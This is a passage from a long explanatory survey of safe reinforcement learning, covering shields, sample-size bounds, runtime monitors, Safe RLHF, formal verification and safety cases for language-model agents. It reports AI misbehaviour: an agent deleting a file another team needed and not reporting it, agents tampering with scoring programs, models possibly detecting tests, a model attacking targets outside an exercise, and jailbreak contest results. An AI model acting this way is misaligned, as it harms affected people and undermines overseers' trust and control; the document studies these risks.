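| Hopper | 1,000; 100% | 1,000; 100% | 1,005; 98% | 624; 0% |

The Gaussian process shield reached 100% in all ten environments, but only once the model was well calibrated. Early in training, the agent still broke the safety rules. The theorem assumes calibration, so it does not cover early training, when the agent knows least about its environment.

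In Hopper, the shield replaced every action with the backup policy's. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright but used nothing it had learned. The 90% safety bound stated for this task also requires larger ellipsoids than the program uses. The program sets their size with a formula for a single variable, but in Hopper's 11 dimensions an ellipsoid of that size contains a normally distributed state only about 76% of the time, not 99.99%.

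### How many samples a 1% limit demands

In an environment with a finite number of states, the designer can estimate each transition probability from data and put an interval around it. Suppose a drone steers north from a certain cell $n$ times and never drifts into the building beside it. The calculation is the same as for failure-free test runs, except that the standard 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, leaves 2.5% on each side. Its upper end is therefore the chance of drifting $p$ at which such a clean record has a probability of 2.5%:

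$$(1-p)^n = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

After a move has been tried 100 times without going wrong, the upper end of its estimated risk is 3.6%. A shield that assumes the worst case uses that figure, so with a 1% threshold it blocks the move even though it has never gone wrong. The shield allows the move only after 368 tries without a failure.

A shield needs many such intervals to hold at once. With 1,000 states, four actions and three outcomes per action, there are 12,000 probabilities, and each interval can have an error probability of only $0.05/12{,}000$.

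| What the data must establish | Samples of each action in each state |
|---|---|
| Risk below 1% for one action, no drift observed | 368 |
| The same, with drifts on 0.5% of moves | about 1,600 |
| Risk below 1% for one move, all 12,000 intervals correct | 1,302 |
| Risk below 1% for a flight of 100 such moves, all intervals correct | about 131,000 |

Requiring all the intervals to be correct multiplies the number of samples by less than four. Limiting the risk of a whole flight requires far more samples, because dividing that risk evenly among the moves allows each one a risk of only 0.01%. At that level, the 4,000 pairs of states and actions require about 523 million samples in total.

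The lower end of the safety estimate never reaches certainty, no matter how many times the drone moves without drifting, because a rare drift may not have happened yet. Data alone therefore cannot support an absolute shield. The designer must also know which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

The intervals assume that the samples are independent and that the probabilities stay the same. A user can look for changes in the probabilities by comparing older and newer data. If the list of states omits something that affects the risk, such as wind speed, samples from calm days produce a narrow interval that is wrong on windy days.

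### Shields built from samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use such intervals in their robust shield. They assume the worst probabilities the intervals allow, and the agent divides its risk budget accordingly. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows meets the risk limit in the real environment.

They tested the shield in six environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and 95% confidence that all the intervals were correct. One environment was a version of *Pac-Man* with 4,624 safety-relevant states and a 5% limit on the chance of being caught. They compared the shield with one that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, which often broke the limit when given a small or moderate number of samples. An action with a 10% risk of harm, for instance, has a 35% chance of causing none in ten trials,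 and such a shield would then treat it as harmless.

The robust shield met the limits but blocked more actions, so the agent earned less reward. In a version of *Pac-Man* where the player sometimes slips, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the reward came close to what the agent earned with exact probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a 5% limit, so the safety claim depends mainly on the theorem. The two error rates also combine. If there is a 5% chance that the intervals are wrong and a 5% risk of a violation if they are right, the chance of a violation on the next run can be almost 10%.

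These samples came from a simulator that can start in any state, including just in front of a ghost. Sampling dangerous actions with a real drone means crashing it. Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shield doesn't need such a simulator because it learns from the agent's ordinary training. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. By default, the program updates its estimates of these probabilities and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

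A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement by blocking actions it has too little data about, because the agent then never collects more. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. But with unrestricted random choices, the shield no longer protects the agent throughout training.

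They repeated each experiment 100 times. In the environment with the gravity well, the final results were:

| Shield | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 30.4 |
| Exact probabilities | 4.5% | 19.9 |
| Adaptive | 3.9% | 8.3 |

The adaptive shield was as safe as the one with exact probabilities, but the agent earned less than half the reward. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe despite a 5% threshold for each decision. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and the shield kept it on that route because less familiar ones looked riskier. More frequent updates did not reliably help. In a task where the agent must walk around a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7% and turned a positive reward into a negative one.

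The default method for estimating intervals carries no statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues also tried Hoeffding's inequality, which gives intervals that do have one. In its basic form, the inequality needs 18,445 samples to estimate a single probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, because it doesn't account for the lower variance of rare events. In the experiments, the Hoeffding intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

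### From camera images to states

All these methods assume that the agent's state is known. A robot with a camera has to estimate its state from images, and the estimate can be wrong.

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) tried to extend safety proofs to agents that learn from images. In their system, VSRL, an object detector finds the positions of the agent and the obstacles in each image, and a monitor uses these positions to check the proposed action. If the action is unsafe, VSRL replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one. The policy still receives the whole image, so it can learn about objects that matter only for the reward.

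The researchers derived the monitor from a proof in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems. For a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at speed $v$ and can brake at rate $B$, acceleration $a$ is safe until the next decision, $T$ seconds later, if

$$2B(d - \epsilon) > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2 + 2Tv),$$

where $d$ is the measured distance and $\epsilon$ the largest possible error in it. At 5 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds, a vehicle that keeps its speed needs 3 metres to stop. If the measured distance can be wrong by half a metre, the monitor requires 3.5 metres.

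VSRL took no unsafe actions during training in any of four simple two-dimensional environments. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting crosses, avoiding circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
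| Cleaning up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last environment, hitting an obstacle creates more mess, and the agent can earn rewards for cleaning it up. The monitor blocked this exploit without any change to the reward.

The proof assumes that the detector's error never exceeds $\epsilon$, that the equations of motion cover everything the real system can do, and that a safe action always remains available. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. The limit on detector error was easy to meet in their tests, where the objects always looked alike and they trained the detector on synthetic images made from one picture of each object. It is much harder to meet for a drone outdoors. If the detector misses a power line entirely, rather than misjudging its position by half a metre, the monitor receives no obstacle and allows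 the drone to fly into the line.

Testing the detector on labelled images measures how often its error exceeds $\epsilon$, but cannot prove that it never does. The chance of a violation is then at most the chance that the error exceeds $\epsilon$ at some point during the run. The failure rate per image can misrepresent this chance, because fog or low sun may hide the same obstacle in every image for several seconds.

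### Stronger assumptions or wider reach

Zhao and colleagues find throughout their survey that methods with strong safety guarantees need assumptions that few real systems meet. One method, ShieldNN, is designed specifically for the equations of a simple bicycle model and proves safety for vehicles that obey them. Another works with any system for which the designer has an accurate simulator. A third needs only recorded data that cover the state space in a grid and a limit on how steeply the dynamics can change, but its guarantee is probabilistic. Lagrangian methods need no such knowledge and apply to almost any robot, but provide no guarantee for individual states.

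A designer can also weaken an assumption so that the proof covers more conditions, but the robot must then be more cautious and can do less. The drone under the ceiling, for example, needs 0.8 metres to stop from 4 m/s when only gravity (10 m/s²) slows it. If the model allows for updraughts that push it up at 2 m/s², the drone must reserve 1 metre. For updraughts of 5 m/s² it must reserve 1.6 metres, and for 10 m/s² it can no longer count on stopping.

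### Monitoring for model error

While the robot runs, a monitor can check after each step whether the model allows the transition that just occurred. Hunt and colleagues describe such a monitor from earlier work by Fulton and Platzer. As long as every transition passes, the safety proof applies to the run so far. If one fails, the operator knows that the proof no longer applies.

The warning may come too late. Suppose the model allows for updraughts of up to 2 m/s², and the drone, climbing at 4 m/s, starts to brake 1 metre below the ceiling. If the true updraught is 3 m/s², the monitor can detect the error almost at once, because the drone slows at only 7 m/s² and the model predicts at least 8 m/s². But the drone now needs 1.14 metres to stop, and it can't brake harder because its motors are already off. With a margin of 20 centimetres, it would have stopped in time, and the operator could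 have switched to a more cautious shield for the rest of the flight.

Errors in probabilities take longer to detect, since no single gust contradicts a model in which gusts are rare. If the model puts the chance of a gust at 1% per move and the true figure is 2%, a monitor needs about 800 moves to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. About 16 gusts will hit the drone during those moves.

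## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers of language models first train a network to continue text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for giving answers that people prefer or for completing tasks. Many of these models now work as agents that run commands, change files and write to people. A safety proof for such an agent needs the same parts as one for a drone: a state, an environment model, a set of unsafe states, and a policy or filter that someone can check.

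### An agent that edits files and sends messages

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

A program can read part of the state exactly, such as each file's name, size and owner. But the harm in this test depended on whether another team still needed the file, and the disk may hold no record of that.

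Engineers can also model only part of the agent's environment. They designed the file system, so they know what each command does to it, but nobody has such a model of the people who receive the agent's messages. A worst-case model would have to include everything a recipient might do. If a recipient might do something harmful no matter what the message says, a shield has to block all messages.

How well a filter can enforce a rule depends on what it needs to know:

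| Rule | What the filter needs to know | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Change files only in the project folder | The location of each file | Yes |
| Send nothing outside the company after opening a confidential file | Whether the agent has opened one | Yes, with a small automaton |
| Delete no file that somebody needs | Other people's plans | Only by asking them |
| Do not mislead the recipient | What the recipient will believe | No |

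The automaton for the second rule has three states. It starts in "clear", moves to "exposed" when the agent opens a confidential file, and moves to "failed" if the agent then sends something outside the company. A filter that blocks outgoing messages in "exposed" guarantees that the agent never reaches "failed", whatever the language model does. The proof assumes that confidential files are labeled correctly and that every route out of the company passes through the filter. If the agent can save text to a folder that a customer also reads, the environment model is missing a transition. The filter also blocks harmless messages, such as one confirming a meeting with a customer, once the agent has opened a single confidential file.

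The language model itself is far beyond what current verifiers can check. Language models commonly have billions of parameters, far more than any network in VNN-COMP. Their possible inputs are also too numerous to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, called tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. For now, a proof can cover the filter and its rules but not the model.

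*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) presents a method for specifying the unsafe set. The method infers safety rules in ordinary language from example texts and from interaction with the environment. In a small text-based navigation task, the resulting agent handled changed conditions and hostile prompts better than one trained in the standard way. A designer can read and correct such rules, but something must still decide whether a given action breaks them, and a proof of safety would have to cover that decision too.

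### Safe RLHF

The standard way to train a language model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score $R$. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

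so a lead of two points means that about 88% of people would prefer $y_1$.

A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, although a refusal can be harmless and useless at once. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two and brought the constrained MDP to language models:

1. Crowdworkers rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
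2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the labels, and gives harmful answers a positive cost $C$ and harmless ones a negative cost.
3. Reinforcement learning raises the reward while a Lagrangian multiplier, the adjustable price described earlier, keeps the cost within its limit.

The cost model treats $\sigma(C)$ as the probability that an answer is harmful, so a cost of −2 corresponds to about 12% and a cost of 0 to 50%.

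Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt $x$ and every answer $y$. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible answers, they replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

Limiting the average cost guarantees less here than in an ordinary constrained MDP, where a budget of zero leaves practically no room for violations. Harmless answers have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If 95% of answers are harmless with a cost of −3 and 5% are harmful with a cost of 20, the average is −1.85, and the model meets the limit of $-d$ for any $d$ up to 1.85.

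The margin $d$ is meant to control how often harmful answers occur, but the inequality only loosely bounds their share. If no answer has a cost below $-m$, the inequality guarantees that the share of harmful answers is below $1 - d/m$, which is 80% when $m = 10$ and $d = 2$. A designer could instead assign a cost of 1 to each answer that the cost model classifies as harmful and 0 to the rest, so that the average cost equals the share of answers classified as harmful.

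Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds, collecting fresh human labels for each. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from the model and added the prompts that succeeded to the training data. Human evaluators judged the final model considerably more helpful and more harmless than the original. Like the measurements for deep RECREG, these judgments are evidence that the model was safer than before.

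### Successors with proofs

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier Safe RLHF methods had only experimental support. It models a conversation as a constrained MDP with no fixed end and presents two algorithms that learn directly from human preferences instead of fitting a reward model. The paper proves that both converge to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and that the training steps, conversation length and human comparisons they need grow only polynomially with the required accuracy.

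An algorithm can converge to a safe policy and still run unsafe ones during training. Algorithms of this kind run slightly altered copies of the policy and ask people to judge the results, and a copy may exceed the limit even if the original does not. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an interior-point method, which keeps policies at a distance from the limit, and proves that, with high probability, every policy run during training, including the altered copies, meets all the constraints. The constraints limit only expected totals, so a policy that meets them can still give some harmful answers.

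*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which tests the model after training, much as Seldonian algorithms do. The model passes if an upper confidence bound on its average cost doesn't exceed the cost limit. For example, if 1,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 4, the 95% upper bound is about −0.09, and the model passes a cost limit of zero. With 100 answers and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is about 0.36 and the model fails. In experiments on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability.

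*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for the strongest guarantee, a constraint that holds with probability 1. It leaves the trained model unchanged and treats writing an answer as a constrained MDP with a separate safety cost. The environment model is exact, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. The difficulty lies instead in the cost function, because if it gives a harmful answer a cost of zero, the model can produce that answer every time and still satisfy the constraint.

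The guarantees for HC-RLHF and for almost-sure safety therefore apply to a learned cost. The difference between that cost and real harm is the unproved error $\eta$ from the discussion of learned definitions. The two algorithms that query people directly don't use a learned reward model, but the judges' mistakes still affect their results.

A confidence limit on an average holds only for the distribution that supplied the test prompts, and an attacker can choose other prompts. The AI security company Gray Swan pays people to try to get past the safeguards of language models. In its November 2026 contest, reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Against the most resistant of the 24 ranked models, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them against that model would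 have a 95% chance of at least one success.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a standard for AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of violating the specification.

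The case for the proposal is that a proof covers everything the world model allows, whereas tests cover only the situations somebody tried. The world model also need not describe the whole world. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and it can err on the side of including too much where details are uncertain. For the file agent, a rule about folders requires a model of the file system but not of colleagues' psychology.

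In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Proofs are about symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a proof.

The reply that a world model can include too much only partly answers the critics. In the drone grid with the rare gust, a model that allowed for everything left no safe action. The disagreement is therefore about whether a given task has a model broad enough to be true and narrow enough to permit useful work. Such a model exists for rules about folders and addresses. Nobody has produced one for the effects of a persuasive message on its reader, which are the kind of effect the critics worry about.

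The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical "cyber and cyber-physical systems". The method suits this aim because software follows exact rules that its designers wrote. However, the guarantee covers only the systems that the agents verify, so it is narrower than a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

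One group of projects is developing languages for world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. Several have closed, including one on learning-theoretic AI safety. Among the active projects, Alessandro Abate leads a team working on the formal certification of AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe is extending supermartingale certificates to temporal logic. The programme's open funding call is for cybersecurity.

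### What cheap proofs change

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs, and programs such as Lean check every step. A user has to trust the checker and read the theorem's statement, but doesn't have to trust the system that found the proof. This helps most when a proof is hard to find and easy to check, as with barrier functions and supermartingales. ARIA plans to use certificates of this kind to show that a controller meets its specification in a given world model. Engineers could also ask an AI system to prove that no programming error in the file agent's filter lets a forbidden command through. Such proofs used to take specialists a great deal of time.

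Making proofs easier to produce does not help when the statement to be proved is false. Every ranked model in Gray Swan's contest failed to resist some prompts, so none of them can be proved to resist all prompts without further protection. Even a true statement may have no proof short enough to be practical. Proving that a network has no unsafe input belongs to a class of problems for which most computer scientists doubt that short proofs always exist, and where no short proof exists, even a better human or AI mathematician could not find one.

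The checker also cannot verify that the theorem states the property people want. To prove that the agent never deletes a file in use, an AI system first has to define "in use" in terms of the disk, perhaps as "opened within the last 30 days". The proof can then be correct even though the agent deletes a file that a team opens once a quarter. When the same AI system writes the world model, the specification and the proof, people still have to examine the world model and the specification. This becomes a larger share of the work as proofs get easier to produce.

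### What developers rely on instead

Developers rely on arguments and measurements for their most capable models. The arguments are increasingly safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include a proof, for instance about a sandbox, but its conclusion is a judgement about everything the proof doesn't cover.

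OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems behave in new and complex ways as they reach new levels of capability.

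*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes the procedure in the guidelines. The document has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A colleague from outside the training team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and a discovery that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run. This last rule specifies what happens when an assumption in the argument fails, much as a runtime monitor does for a proof.

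Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a detailed example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". The report supports this claim with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment of the current ones. From each line, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A reader's guide, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, notes that the report treats its other two threats, automated research and chemical or biological weapons, less formally.

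Four moderate pieces of evidence are weaker together if they could all be wrong for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose the odds of misalignment start at one to one and each independent piece of evidence divides them by three. Four independent pieces lower the probability of misalignment to about 1%, but if all four repeat the same information, it falls only to 25%. One possible shared reason is that models detect when they are being tested, and Anthropic lists among the section's limitations the chance that this is more common than it believes.

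METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than the strength of the safeguards or alignment training. That argument will stop holding as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review is itself an expert judgement, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

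In December 2026, Gray Swan published measurements of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The test averages the cheating rate over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that each variant of a scenario runs five times and that the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
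| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large are useful for choosing a model, but they are weaker evidence about a particular deployment. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one of 25 scenarios, and never in the others, could have an average rate of 0.8%, but a company whose work resembles that one scenario would see the higher rate. Even at 0.8% per task, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks.

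Measured rates can also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search records of an agent's reasoning and actions for prohibited steps. This monitor may miss some, so AISI treats its figures as lower limits. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

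A rate measured on one model also does not carry over to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which models had to complete a cybersecurity exercise while another AI system simulated the results of their actions. With its protective filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. An operator relying on the earlier models' rates would have underestimated the new model's risk.
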